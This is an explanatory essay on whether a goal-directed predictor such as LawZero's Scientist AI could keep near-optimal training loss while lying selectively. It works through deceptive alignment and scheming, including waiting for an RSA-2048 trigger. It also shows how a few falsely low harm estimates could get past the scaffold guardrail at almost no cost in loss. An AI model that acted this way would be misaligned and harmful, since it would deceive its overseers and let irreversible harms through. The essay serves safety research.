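# Whether a goal-directed predictor could keep near-optimal loss while deviating selectively

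## Predictors, training loss and hidden aims

A probabilistic predictor is a system that takes a question in some context and returns a probability for the answer. One example is a weather service's rain model. Another is a language model just after its first stage of training, when it gives a probability to each possible next word. Developers train such systems by comparing their probabilities with the true answers and adjusting the systems to improve the match. Some researchers worry that a system trained only in this way could still end up with a hidden aim, meaning a preference over outcomes in the world that shapes its answers and that its designers did not specify. Such a system could still predict well. It could engage in selective deviation, which means answering as an honest predictor would on almost everything and misleading only on a few questions, chosen because the answers matter.

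Whether such a system could come through training depends on how its predictions are scored. The standard score is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to the actual outcome. It is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base 2. If it rains on 80 days out of 100, a forecaster who says 80 percent every day has a loss of 0.22 nats on each rainy day and 1.61 on each dry one, an average of 0.50. One who always says 50 percent averages 0.69. One who always says 99 percent does very well on rainy days but has a loss of 4.61 nats on each dry day, and averages 0.93. A forecaster who knows only the 80 percent figure can't do better than 0.50, because the weather on any given day remains uncertain. Excess loss is the amount above that minimum, which is 0.19 nats for the forecaster who says 50 percent and 0.43 for the one who says 99 percent.

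Training uses the average of such losses over many questions, weighted by how often each question comes up. A network produces all its answers from one set of adjustable numbers, and each training step changes them slightly based on the combined errors on a small batch of questions. A question that makes up a millionth of the training stream therefore contributes to these changes about one time in a million. Two predictors can have the same average loss even if one is slightly off everywhere and the other is exact nearly everywhere but badly wrong in a few places. This is why selective deviation seems, at least in theory, to add little to the average loss.

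### The Scientist AI predictor

Much of the recent argument concerns Scientist AI, a proposal from LawZero, the organisation that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded to work on safer AI. At its core is a predictor that is supposed to have no goals of its own. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) set out requirements for this predictor and argue that training would rarely produce a dangerous one. They do not report a trained system.

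Each query gives the predictor a statement and a context, and the predictor keeps no memory between queries. A statement is a sentence that asserts something definite about the world, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030", and it names a variable that is either true or false. "Hello!" and "Red is the best color" don't qualify, but they can be turned into statements by attributing them to someone, since it is either true or false that a certain person said hello or prefers red.

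The predictor's training data contain two kinds of record. A factual observation reports a direct measurement, the output of a computation, or a proven statement. Nearly everything else is recorded as a communication act, which states that someone made a claim at a particular time and place. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a claim in the Flat Earth Society's FAQ that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 m/s². The record asserts only that the claim appeared there in 2025. Whether the claim is true remains an open variable, and the predictor has to infer its probability from the rest of the data. *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), explains that if somebody flooded the internet with text saying that the Earth is flat, an ordinary language model would come to repeat it, while this predictor would mostly learn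 more about the people who say so.

The predictor is trained to match a Bayesian posterior. The designers start from a prior P₀, a distribution over possible causal models of the world that favours short descriptions, and condition it on the fixed dataset Dₙ to get the posterior Pₙ(·) = P₀(· | Dₙ). The training objective is zero when the predictor matches this posterior on every query and positive otherwise, so it works like an excess loss, although Bengio and colleagues leave the exact formula open. They call an answer "honest" if it is close to the posterior. An honest answer can be wrong if the data are misleading or the prior is poor, but it is calculated without regard to the effects of giving it.

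The predictor can answer a question in two ways. It can return a probability directly, in one run of the input through the network's layers (a forward pass). Alternatively, a second component called the Explainer can propose a handful of intermediate statements that bear on the question, such as a proof sketch for a mathematical conjecture. The predictor judges how probable each statement is, and the system averages the results over several sets of statements. Where the data contain somebody's claim, the Explainer must include the truth of that claim among its statements, which is how training reaches facts that no record states outright. The formal argument uses one symbol for both kinds of answer, but a hidden aim would have to work differently in each. It would have to act within the network's fixed number of steps in a direct answer, and through readable statements or slanted judgments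 of them in an averaged one.

Ordinary program code, called the scaffold, sits between the predictor and its users and applies a guardrail. The designers first specify a harmful event. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold queries the predictor for the probability of that harm if the answer is released and if no answer is released. It compares the two in log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by a set threshold or more. For example, a rise in probability from one in a thousand to two in a thousand raises the log-odds by about 0.69. The same check can vet the actions of another AI system that people do not fully trust.

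The guardrail relies on the predictor's own harm estimates, so a misleading predictor can get past it by underestimating harm in selected cases. The guardrail also checks only one release at a time. Bengio and colleagues point out that many individually acceptable releases could be unacceptable together, and they have to separately assume that this does not happen with an honest predictor.

The remaining ingredient is consequence-invariant training, in which no signal rewards or selects a predictor for what its answers bring about after release. This excludes reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes and less obvious forms of such selection, such as deploying several saved versions of the network and keeping the one whose forecasts came out best. The predictor still learns to forecast the effects of its own answers, but those forecasts are never used as a reward. If someone later records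 what happened, the records go into the dataset for a new training run like any other data.

A toy example from the same paper shows why the requirement is needed. A marker moves one step left or right at each tick, and whatever probability the predictor publishes for a step to the right, anywhere between one quarter and three quarters, becomes the actual probability. Every forecast in that range is correct, so accuracy does not determine which one the predictor publishes, and it could steer the marker toward a chosen spot without ever making a wrong forecast. Bengio and colleagues therefore state the requirement as a symmetry. If futures that the prior treats as equally likely are swapped, in this case left for right, training must proceed in the same way. A predictor that itself had this symmetry would pull the marker equally toward mirror-image positions, so it could not steer the marker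 to +5 from every side. It could still hold the marker at zero, which is its own mirror image.

They require the symmetry only of the training process, since a half-trained predictor will break it through lopsided errors, and they concede that testing for it from outside is difficult. Consequence-invariance therefore removes one reason for training to produce a hidden aim, but it does not by itself show that the finished predictor lacks one.

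### What counts as an aim

One family of definitions goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that people may attribute beliefs and desires to a thing when doing so helps predict what it does. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this into a calculation. They describe a "device" by its rule from inputs to outputs and an "agent" by the goal it optimises, give devices and agents equal prior weight, and use Bayes' rule to find which better explains the observed behaviour. In the most general version, each extra bit of description halves a hypothesis's prior weight.

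Under this definition, a falling stone is a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because its two descriptions are about the same length. The policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, looks more like an agent, because "it wants to win" is far shorter than a list of its weights. The network only maps board positions to moves, so a system can count as an agent without visible planning.

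MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, treat a system as goal-directed toward an outcome to the extent that assuming it optimises for that outcome predicts its behaviour better than chance. They measure the improvement in log loss. If a mouse heads for the cheese 80 percent of the time, the best goal-based model of it has a loss of 0.50 nats per move and a coin toss has a loss of 0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. These are the same numbers as in the rain example. A mouse that always heads for the cheese scores 0.69. They also prove that a system scores zero for any goal its behaviour cannot affect, so a predictor whose answers influence nothing has no aim in this sense.

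A selective deviator does not fit these definitions neatly. An honest predictor already counts as goal-directed if its goal is its own accuracy, so the relevant goal here must concern the world beyond the answer. The deviator also behaves honestly almost everywhere, so "it approximates the posterior" describes nearly all of its behaviour. Adding the further goal to that description is justified only if the goal takes fewer bits to state than a list of the few remaining answers.

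LawZero's researchers instead judge goal-directedness by outcomes. Fornasiere and colleagues call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. Bengio and colleagues add that a system's behaviour shows intention when it reliably reaches an outcome that unaimed behaviour would almost never reach. The share of deviant answers does not matter under this test, so twenty wrong answers in a billion would qualify if they regularly brought about something that twenty random errors would not.

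The test is much weaker for outcomes that are easy to hit. If a single wrong answer is enough to cause some harm, careless predictors will sometimes cause it too, and the harm alone won't show whether a predictor was aiming for it. Bengio and colleagues therefore limit their argument to harms that require many deviations from the honest answer, or very large ones. The test also requires showing that a predictor causes the outcome "reliably", which takes repeated trials, and nobody would want to repeat some harms. Still, the behavioural test is closer to what matters for safety than the definitions based on explanation, which are useful for asking how much a network has to store in order to contain a goal at all.

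### Where a deviation could fall

The price of a deviation in training depends on where it falls, and three situations are easy to confuse.

The predictor could give a misleading answer to a question that appears in training, but only rarely. Each such answer would still increase the training loss, if only slightly. Designers can make the increase larger by asking the question more often, and Bengio and colleagues require that harm questions of the kind the guardrail uses make up at least a fixed share of training.

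A predictor might behave honestly except on inputs that training never contains, such as questions that mention an event from after the data were collected. Its training loss would then be identical to that of a predictor that behaves honestly on those inputs too, so only the way networks generalize to new inputs could prevent the deviation. In principle, the Scientist AI objective leaves no such gap because it covers every query in a fixed and enormous family, but a real training run would get through only a tiny sample of them.

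Some statements have a truth that nobody observes, such as those about the intentions, thoughts and beliefs of agents, which Bengio and colleagues mention. A question about a minister's real motive might come up thousands of times in training without any record of the right answer, so there is nothing to compute a log loss against. The posterior still gives a statement about that motive a definite probability, but training can enforce this probability only indirectly, through the statement's fit with others that the data do settle. Part of the guardrail's work has the same problem, because it compares what would happen if an answer went out with what would happen if it did not, and only one of the two ever occurs. To address this, the design requires predictions about the future to reuse the causal mechanisms that already explain past data. How tightly this constrains an answer about harm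 depends on how much similar material the past data contain.

There are three main positions on whether selective deviation is a serious prospect. The first is that a goal-directed predictor could keep a nearly perfect average loss because a few well-chosen deviations would barely change the average. The second, held by LawZero and based on a theorem with substantial assumptions, is that dangerous predictors are so rare among predictors of equal loss that training without a signal about consequences would almost never produce one. The third is that a deviating hypothesis would mislead a learner only a limited number of times if the learner keeps considering many hypotheses, including an honest one.

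## The case that rare, well-chosen deviations cost almost nothing

If a predictor misleads on a few questions and is otherwise honest, its average loss exceeds that of a fully honest predictor by the share of training questions on which it misleads, multiplied by the average excess loss on those answers. People who take selective deviation seriously start from this calculation, because a system that needs to mislead on only a few questions can keep the share extremely small.

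### What a misleading answer costs

Take a yes-or-no question whose honest probability is p. A predictor that answers q instead has an expected excess loss of

D = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the honest probability of some harm is 0.99 and the predictor says 0.01, D comes to 0.98 × ln 99, or about 4.5 nats. That is a large error for one question. The forecaster who always said 50 percent in the rain example had an excess loss of only 0.19 nats per day.

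Suppose that harm questions carry 1 percent of the training weight, and that the predictor tells this lie on one harm question in a million. It then lies on one training question in 100 million, and its average loss rises by 4.5 divided by 100 million, or 0.000000045 nats. A forecaster who gave every fair coin a 50.015 percent chance of heads would have the same excess loss. Any large network probably has many ordinary errors that raise its loss by more than this. Bengio and colleagues require the training objective to be a weighted average of losses on individual questions, so the same arithmetic applies to the Scientist AI predictor if those losses behave like log loss.

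Testing would not easily reveal the difference either. In a test of a million questions drawn the same way as the training questions, the predictor has about a 1 percent chance of lying at least once. With a million harm questions the chance rises to 63 percent, but the testers would then see one confident forecast that failed, at a loss of 4.6 nats. An honest predictor has the same loss whenever something it rated at 1 percent happens, which should be once in every hundred such forecasts.

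Asking more harm questions increases the loss from lying only in proportion to their share of training. If harm questions made up half of training, the lies would add 50 times as much loss, or about 0.0000023 nats. The minimum weight in the Scientist AI design covers harm questions as a class, so the system can still choose which of them to lie about. To make each lie add a large loss, the designers would have to know in advance which questions the system would lie about.

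Many useful lies would add less to the predictor's expected log loss than the one in the example. Suppose that releasing an answer would raise the probability of harm from 0.1 percent to 1 percent, which is an increase of 2.3 in log-odds, and that the guardrail withholds answers when the increase reaches 0.69. The predictor can get the answer released by reporting that the probability of harm after release would be 0.12 percent. This adds 0.012 nats to its expected loss, about 1/360 as much as saying 0.01 in place of 0.99, because confusing two small probabilities has little effect on expected log loss.

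Scoring a predictor by its worst answer instead of its average loss would count a lie in full, but computing that score would require finding the worst answer among an enormous number of questions. The total loss over a long training run is also much larger than the average loss, which matters for a learner that weighs all its evidence together.

### Inputs that training never contains

By the same arithmetic, a deviation on a question absent from training does not raise the average training loss at all. The average excess loss is the sum of w(x)D(x) over all questions, where w(x) is the share of training that question x makes up and D(x) is the excess loss on it. If x is absent from training, w(x) = 0, so its term is zero however large D(x) is.

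An objective can formally cover every question, but its weights must add up to one, so at most a trillion questions can have a weight of one in a trillion or more. There are vastly more possible hundred-word questions than that, so nearly all of them must have weights too small for any training run to reach. Even in the running example, a short training run of 100 million questions has a 37 percent chance of including none of those on which the predictor would lie.

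A system could also wait for an input that nobody can put into training. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) mentions the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two unknown primes. Checking a proposed pair of factors takes one multiplication, but finding them is far beyond present methods. A system that misled only on inputs containing the factors would be honest on every question anyone could ask it today.

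More demanding training does not close this gap. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) uses "slack" to mean how far training allows performance to fall below the best available. Carlsmith suspects that the prediction stage of training leaves less slack than later reinforcement learning, so small but regular losses should matter more for a pure predictor. But he also describes a model rewarded for collecting gold coins in an environment where coins are the only gold objects. A model whose goal is coins and one whose goal is anything gold get the same score, however little slack there is. To tell them apart, the trainers have to add another gold object, such as a gold cupcake, and see which model pursues it.

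### Deceptive alignment

The arithmetic does not explain why a system with its own aim would answer honestly on the other 99,999,999 questions in every 100 million. Hubinger and colleagues proposed an explanation, which they called deceptive alignment. They consider a trained network that searches for outputs that score well on an internal objective, which may differ from the training objective. If the network's internal objective concerns the future, and the network understands that training will alter that objective if it scores badly on the training objective, it can protect its internal objective by scoring well now.

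Their toy example is a robot that crosses a three-by-three grid five times. Training favours reaching corner A, but the robot's objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. Only the first two crossings are training, and if the robot heads for B in either of them, training changes its objective to A. A robot that heads for B on the first crossing therefore reaches it only once, while one that goes to A during training and to B afterwards reaches B three times.

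This strategy makes sense only if the system has an objective that extends past the next update to its parameters. The system must also understand roughly what training selects for, though it need not know anything about the algorithm. Finally, it must expect the threat of modification to end eventually, and even a mistaken expectation could produce the same behaviour.

Carlsmith studies a narrower case that he calls scheming, in which a system performs well in training to gain power later for itself or other AI systems. His conditions are similar. The system must understand its own situation, have goals that extend beyond the period whose results affect its training, and believe that performing well now will serve those goals.

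One reason such an aim might last is that it stops affecting the system's behaviour in training. Hubinger and colleagues argue that once a system concentrates entirely on scoring well, training puts little pressure on its underlying objective, which may then become fixed. Carlsmith doubts that this reliably protects the objective. A network's goals may be tangled up with its skills, so that updates which improve the skills also keep changing the goals. A goal that makes no difference to behaviour could also drift. A system that expected to lose its goal anyway would have less reason to behave well to protect it.

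He also asks whether the later benefit would be large and likely enough to justify what the system gives up by cooperating. This obstacle looks small for a pure predictor. Training uses its answers only to calculate the loss, so it gives up almost nothing by answering honestly.

### What a predictor without memory could do

Bengio and colleagues consider the predictor's lack of memory a further protection against strategies that depend on a persistent state. It protects against some parts of deceptive alignment more than others.

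A predictor needs no memory to have an aim that extends beyond the current answer, because its weights are the same for every query and a preference stored in them would be present each time. A chess program that keeps nothing from one move to the next can still play every position to win. Training on pure prediction, however, does not encourage such an aim. Hubinger and colleagues think long-range objectives are most plausible where the training task itself calls for planning across episodes. Prediction scores each answer separately. Carlsmith points out that selection can still produce aims that extend further than anything it rewards. Evolution has been running for only a few billion years, yet some people care about what happens in a trillion years. But he also notes that, until a system understands its situation, training works against a long-range goal whenever that goal makes performance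 worse.

It is harder to judge how much a model would know about its training. Data that describe the world also describe machine learning, and Carlsmith expects capable models to learn about it. He is less sure that they would have self-locating knowledge, such as which model they are and who is training them, because predicting text may not give a model much of a concept of itself. However, a system might need very little of this knowledge. It could decide that it will probably do better by scoring well now and learning more later, whoever it is and whatever the date.

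The Scientist AI predictor would receive some relevant information as part of its job, because the guardrail uses it to answer a question about what will happen if the predictor's own answer is released. Answering that question well requires information about how people use the predictor's outputs. It is less clear that the network would connect the predictor named in the question with the computation it is performing at that moment, and accurate answers do not obviously require this connection.

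The lack of memory matters most when the system has to judge whether a deviation will be worthwhile. Hubinger and colleagues list signs that a system could use to tell that training is over. A stateless predictor cannot use several of them, because they depend on something carried over from earlier steps, such as accumulated memories or traces of parameter updates. It can still use anything in the question itself, including dates and descriptions of a real deployment. Bengio and colleagues also allow the guardrail's questions to include a history of past deployment queries, which would restore some of the memory.

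The grid example shows roughly how much this information helps. A robot that cannot tell which crossing it is on does best by heading for B at random, a little more than half the time. It then reaches B about 1.1 times on average, compared with three times for the robot that knows. A predictor that lied at random would do even worse, since most of its lies would be about things that don't matter to its goal.

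Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a system could get around this problem by looking for opportunities that would be exceptionally good outside training and are too rare to be likely to come up during it. The system would lie whenever the stakes look high enough, without needing to know whether the question is real. A few of those questions may belong to training, but lying on them would raise its average loss only slightly. This version of deceptive alignment best fits a stateless predictor, although the predictor still has to recognise a valuable opportunity from a single question.

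Selective deviation could occur without deceptive alignment. If a predictor's aim conflicted with accuracy on only a few questions, it would answer the others honestly because its aim would give it no reason not to. Like the model that collects anything gold, it would not need to know about training. Such a predictor should be easier to catch than a deceptively aligned one, since it would not try to hide its aim from a test, but testers would still have to find a question on which its aim conflicts with accuracy.

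### When one answer is enough

A single false estimate, which would barely raise the predictor's loss, can be enough to cause irreversible harm. The guardrail lets an answer or action through whenever the estimated rise in harm is below its threshold. If the estimate is falsely low for an irreversible action, such as publishing instructions for making a pathogen, correcting the predictor afterwards cannot undo the result.

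A low rate of deviation can also mean many deviations in total. At the rate in the running example, a guardrail that handled a million harm questions a day would receive about one false estimate daily. If these errors were random, most would probably affect unimportant decisions. A goal-directed system would place them where they served its goal, so the same error rate could do far more damage.

Designers can make single answers less decisive by asking the same question in many forms and acting only if the answers agree, but the same weights produce all of those answers, so the checks are not independent. If the predictor had to repeat each lie across a thousand rewordings, and training contained them all at the same rate, its average loss would still rise by only 0.000045 nats. Predicting 50.5 percent heads for every fair coin would raise the loss by about the same amount. A waiting period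 or a human veto should help more, because neither has to rely on the predictor's estimate.

The safety argument of Bengio and colleagues does not address much of this concern because it excludes harms that a single mistaken prediction is likely to cause. It does cover very large deviations, and an answer of 0.01 instead of 0.99 might count as one, but their examples all require a pattern of false estimates across many queries or users. The excluded cases may be among the most important for a guardrail that controls irreversible actions.

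### Why low loss is not a reason to expect a hidden aim

The same arithmetic applies to harmless oddities. A predictor might say 0.01 whenever a question mentions a certain lighthouse in Norway. If such questions came up once in 100 million, this quirk would add no more to the loss than the lies about harm, and nobody expects training to produce it. Both predictors could have low loss, but that is no reason to expect either. Anyone who expects a hidden aim needs a further argument that training would favour it, such as the claim that a great many different aims would all lead to the same good behaviour in training.

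Hubinger and colleagues distinguish whether their conditions are possible from whether they are likely, and they call their analysis of how training would turn out speculative. Carlsmith gives a probability of about 25 percent, which he describes as a gut estimate, but it applies to a model somewhat better than humans that already has coherent goals and understands its situation, and whose training includes human feedback on long real-world tasks. He assumes goal-directedness at the outset to keep that debate separate, whereas a large part of the dispute about a system trained only to predict is whether it would have goals at all.

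The arithmetic also covers only the misleading answers. A system that looks for opportunities to mislead also has to examine the questions it ends up answering honestly, which could make those answers slightly worse. Hubinger and colleagues think this overhead could be small compared with the effort that a complex task requires. Carlsmith thinks it could be substantial, and that designers might increase it by putting models under more time pressure. If the search added even a millionth of a nat to the loss on every question, it would add about 22 times as much loss as the misleading answers do.

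## The case that dangerous predictors are rare at every level of loss

Bengio and colleagues accept that a predictor with low loss could still be dangerous. They argue that dangerous predictors are a tiny fraction of the predictors at any given loss, and that nothing in consequence-invariant training favours them. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's announcement of the paper, describes this as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

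The harms that concern Bengio and colleagues include an AI system escaping human oversight and a single actor amassing resources. Either would take many misleading answers that serve the same plan. A predictor can be wrong in an enormous number of ways, and in very few of them do the errors serve one plan. Bengio and colleagues compare such an outcome to a needle in a haystack. A search can find it reliably only with some signal that it is getting closer, and their training method doesn't provide one.

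Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, illustrated the idea with Go. (ELK, or eliciting latent knowledge, is the problem of getting a system to report what it knows.) If about one move in 100 keeps a player on course to win, and a game takes about 100 such moves, a player who moves at random wins with probability 0.01^100, or 10^−200, so picking out a winning line of play takes about 664 bits. Bengio proposed this number of bits as a measure of agency and argued that agentic predictors are an exponentially small fraction of possible predictors. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he described the guarantee as protection against anything that a randomly initialised neural network could do only by incredible luck.

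### The theorem

In the formal version, the designers choose a harmful event H and a limit, A_safe, on how much a whole deployment may raise the log-odds of H compared with refusing every query. A predictor is dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would exceed this limit. The honest posterior supplies the probability of H under deployment and under refusal, so the definition covers only danger that one could foresee from the data. A predictor can be dangerous in this sense without having a goal.

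Next, sort all possible predictors by training loss into narrow bands of equal width. Random initialisation gives each predictor some probability of being the starting point of training, and in each band the dangerous ones account for some fraction of that probability. R_shell is the largest such fraction in any band. Training may raise the fraction within a band, which Bengio and colleagues call enrichment. C_bad is a limit on the factor by which it does so, in every band and at every training step. Their main safety result, Theorem 5.26, is that at any step

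probability that the predictor is dangerous ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

At a given step the predictor lies in exactly one band, so the overall probability of danger is an average of the dangerous fractions in the bands, weighted by how likely the predictor is to be in each. Each fraction is at most C_bad times its initial value, by the definition of C_bad, and that initial value is at most R_shell, by the definition of R_shell. The overall probability of danger is therefore at most C_bad times R_shell.

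For example, if at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band and training multiplies that fraction by at most 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If training could multiply the fraction by a billion, the bound would be 1 and therefore uninformative.

Because predictors are compared only with others in the same loss band, training can lower the loss enormously without affecting the bound. C_bad only has to limit any tendency to favour dangerous predictors over harmless ones with the same loss. But the proof doesn't rely on honesty, the Bayesian posterior or consequence-invariance, and would work just as well if the bands sorted predictors by some unrelated quantity. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem is simple algebra once limited enrichment is assumed. The argument depends on their reasons for thinking that both factors are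 small.

They also offer a simpler result for readers who doubt the enrichment assumption. With unlimited computation, the predictor approaches the posterior, and the guarded system becomes as safe as an honest one. This result does not help with selective deviation, because every real training run stops at some positive loss, where a predictor can still be dishonest on a few questions.

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the guarantee would no longer hold if developers fine-tuned an existing language model on the new objective. The algebra would still be valid with that model as the starting point, but there would be no reason to think R_shell was small, because a model trained on human text may already have absorbed goals from the people it imitates. Bengio described two kinds of early experiment, one of which uses this sort of fine-tuning because training a large model from scratch is expensive.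 The theorem may therefore not cover the most capable of the first systems.

### How small the dangerous fraction might be

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the scale with a mental-health chatbot whose replies the predictor checks as a guardrail. Suppose that severely harming many initially healthy users requires the predictor to wrongly approve 100 critical replies to each of 100 users. If 1 percent of the predictors in a loss band made any given one of these 10,000 errors, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. They warn that the 1 percent is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. R_shell is the actual fraction of predictors in the band that make all the errors.

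An appendix gets at the fraction through geometry instead. It bounds the dangerous fraction of a band, after any amount of training, by

exp(K + K_μ + ln N − dΨ).

The term dΨ makes this small. d is the effective number of dimensions in which predictors in the band can differ, which is roughly the number of possible questions, and Ψ measures how quickly dangerous predictors become rarer with each added dimension. The other three terms counteract dΨ. N is the number of different error patterns that would cause the harm. K_μ measures how much random initialisation favours dangerous predictors compared with an even spread over the band. K measures how well the features that training responds to, such as gradients and the curvature of the loss, happen to distinguish dangerous predictors from the rest.

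Lemma B.5 works out Ψ for a symmetric case. It treats each question as a dimension and a predictor's errors as a point on a sphere, so the total squared error is fixed and every way of distributing it is equally likely. Of the d dimensions, m matter for the harm, and a predictor counts as dangerous if at least a share v of its squared error falls on those m. The average share is m/d, and the lemma bounds the chance of reaching v by exp[−(d/2) D(v ‖ m/d)]. Here D is the earlier formula for the extra loss from a misleading answer, with v in place of p and m/d in place of q.

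If 100 of a million dimensions are relevant to harm, the average share is 0.0001. With a threshold of 0.01, which is 100 times that average, D is 0.0362. Multiplying D by half a million gives 18,100, so the bound is about e^−18,100.

That figure is too small, because the formula in the version of 14 July 2026 has the two arguments of D in the wrong order. In a case that can be solved exactly, with 2 relevant dimensions out of 2,000 and the same threshold of 0.01, the chance is 0.99^999, or about 1 in 23,000, but the printed formula gives an upper bound of about 1 in 1.3 million. The standard bound for this distribution uses D(m/d ‖ v). In the larger example it gives about e^−4,744, or 1 in 10^2,060, which is still far too small to matter.

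The choice of threshold affects the bound much more than this correction does. If the harm required a share of only 0.0002, twice the average, instead of 0.01, the corrected bound would be about 1 in 4.6 million. If it required no more than the average share, about half the predictors in the band would meet the threshold. Bengio and colleagues do not estimate the threshold for any real harm.

There is also little reason to expect the threshold to stay fixed as the number of questions grows. A harmful plan needs errors of a certain size on certain questions. Adding ordinary questions with ordinary errors increases the total error but leaves the harmful part unchanged, so the share of the total that the harm requires falls roughly in proportion to the average share. The corrected formula then barely depends on the number of dimensions. If r is the ratio of the required share to the average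 share, the exponent is about (m/2)(r − 1 − ln r). The rarity of dangerous predictors therefore depends mainly on the number of harmful errors and how much larger than usual they have to be, and only slightly on the size of the space.

### Errors that hardly change the loss

The symmetric case also assumes that an error of a given size raises the loss by the same amount in every direction. Bengio and colleagues concede that the exponent can collapse if harmful errors lie along flat directions, in which a predictor can change a lot while its loss hardly changes. Many more predictors with large errors then fit into the same band. Suppose each of the 100 harm-relevant questions in the example had a hundredth of the weight of any other question in the loss. Squared errors on them would typically be 100 times larger at the same overall loss, and close to half the band would reach the threshold.

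Selective deviation relies on this kind of direction, because questions that are rare in training carry little weight in the loss. The lying predictor in the running example has moved a long way along a few such directions.

The design addresses this with a coverage requirement. The objective must give harm questions of the kind the guardrail uses at least a minimum total weight, τ_s. This class of questions must include every question for which releasing the answer could change the probability of the harm. The weights must also stay the same when equally likely futures are swapped. Bengio and colleagues point out that an objective of this form then automatically satisfies their formal symmetry condition.

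With τ_s at 1 percent, a predictor that gave the same lie on every harm question would add 0.045 nats to its loss, which would put it in a visibly worse band. The requirement is much less effective against a predictor that lies selectively. Suppose there are ten billion equally weighted harm questions and the predictor lies on 10,000 of them, or one in a million, which is the number of errors in the chatbot example. The added loss is then the same 0.000000045 nats as before, so the predictor would almost certainly fall into the same band as an otherwise identical honest one.

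A minimum weight for the whole class of harm questions also doesn't guarantee much weight for each one. The guardrail asks two harm questions about every answer it checks, so there could easily be as many harm questions as ordinary ones. If the harm questions shared 1 percent of the weight, each would count about a hundredth as much as an ordinary question. If they shared half, each would count equally. Bengio and colleagues recognise that what matters is how visible harmful errors are in the loss. The coverage requirement makes these errors visible as a class, but the penalty for lying is so small that the case against a selective liar has to rest on such predictors being rare.

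Bengio emphasized the penalty more in an interview with 80,000 Hours. He said that a system has to deviate "quite a bit" from the Bayesian predictor to achieve something bad, and that the training objective pushes it away from such deviations. That is true of a harmful plan that requires errors on a large part of training, but not of one that requires 10,000 errors among billions of questions.

### One cause behind many errors

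The figure of 10^−20,000 holds only if the errors are independent, and an internal aim would make them strongly correlated. A system that wanted to harm the chatbot's users would approve all the harmful replies for the same reason. If one predictor in a trillion at a given loss contained such an aim and could act on it, R_shell would be at least 10^−12, however many separate errors the harm required. If each extra bit of description halves how often a mechanism appears, a frequency of one in a trillion corresponds to a mechanism that takes about 40 bits to add, though how many bits a goal would actually take is a separate dispute.

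Bengio and colleagues reply that harm requires the same structured pattern of errors whether the errors come from an internal optimiser or from ordinary approximation error, and they argue that this pattern is geometrically sparse within a band. This is a fair defence of the theorem, since R_shell counts a predictor with an aim like any other, but a weaker defence of the estimates. Counting errors on a sphere, or multiplying 1 percent by itself 10,000 times, assumes that the answers can vary independently, whereas a network computes all of them from shared weights.

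Bengio and colleagues also reply that the probabilities the predictor gives to the Explainer's intermediate statements must fit together to support the conclusion. A false reassurance about harm would therefore have to be consistent with the rest of the argument or incur extra loss. An internal optimiser would either be visible in the readable explanations or have to maintain a coherent pattern of errors in the probabilities. This should make deception harder for averaged answers, but it does not apply to direct answers, which come without an explanation. Bengio and colleagues also accept that a network could hold beliefs that never appear as statements. They describe the coherent pattern of errors as high-loss behaviour, but its loss could be very small if it covered few enough questions.

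A predictor's harmful errors could share a cause without the predictor having a goal. In the example, a single false belief, that growing emotional dependence on a chatbot is harmless, could lead it to approve thousands of damaging replies. Bengio and colleagues say that a systematic misunderstanding of this kind would make a predictor dangerous if it aligned with the harm. They expect such a misunderstanding to raise the loss because it would conflict with paraphrases, implications and contradictions elsewhere in the data. That seems likely for a broad misunderstanding, but a narrow one would meet fewer such conflicts, and human writers make plenty of narrow mistakes that fit well with their other beliefs.

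### Harms that take little coordination

Even if errors are independent, the dangerous fraction depends heavily on how many of them a harm requires. At the 1 percent rate of the chatbot example, a harm that took three wrong answers would have a dangerous fraction of one in a million. If training raised this a thousandfold, the theorem would allow a chance of one in 1,000. For a harm that took ten wrong answers, the fraction would be 10^−20. Bengio and colleagues largely avoid the problem by excluding harms that need only a few errors.

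The choice of the limit A_safe also matters. If designers tolerate less residual harm, fewer errors are enough to exceed the limit, so more predictors count as dangerous. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off but do not resolve it.

Something other than the predictor could also supply the coordination. When the predictor checks another AI system, the harmful plan can come from that system, and the predictor only has to miss it. An untrained network that outputs close to 50 percent for everything gives nearly the same harm estimate with and without an action, so the estimated increase is close to zero and the guardrail approves the action. If the agent is capable and hostile, most untrained predictors would therefore be dangerous under the paper's definition. R_shell is the largest fraction in any band, including the high-loss bands where training starts, so it would be close to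 one and the theorem would be vacuous.

This is less of a problem for the appendix bound, which treats each band separately and weights it by how likely training is to be there, and nobody would deploy an untrained predictor anyway. But the example undercuts a simple version of the argument. Bengio said in the interview that not much evil could come from a randomly initialised network. That is plausible when the network's own answers are the only route to harm, but it does not hold for a guard, which can allow harm by doing nothing.

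A trained predictor would still have blind spots, and a hostile agent could look for them. Bengio conceded to 80,000 Hours that a completely adversarial case is hopeless, because there will always be some way around an imperfect guardrail. He proposes training the agent and the guardrail together, as one network, so that the agent does not learn to exploit places where the guardrail is uncertain. He would also have the predictor estimate its own reliability and reject questions it might get wrong. The formal paper leaves adversarial queries outside its scope.

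### How much training could favour them

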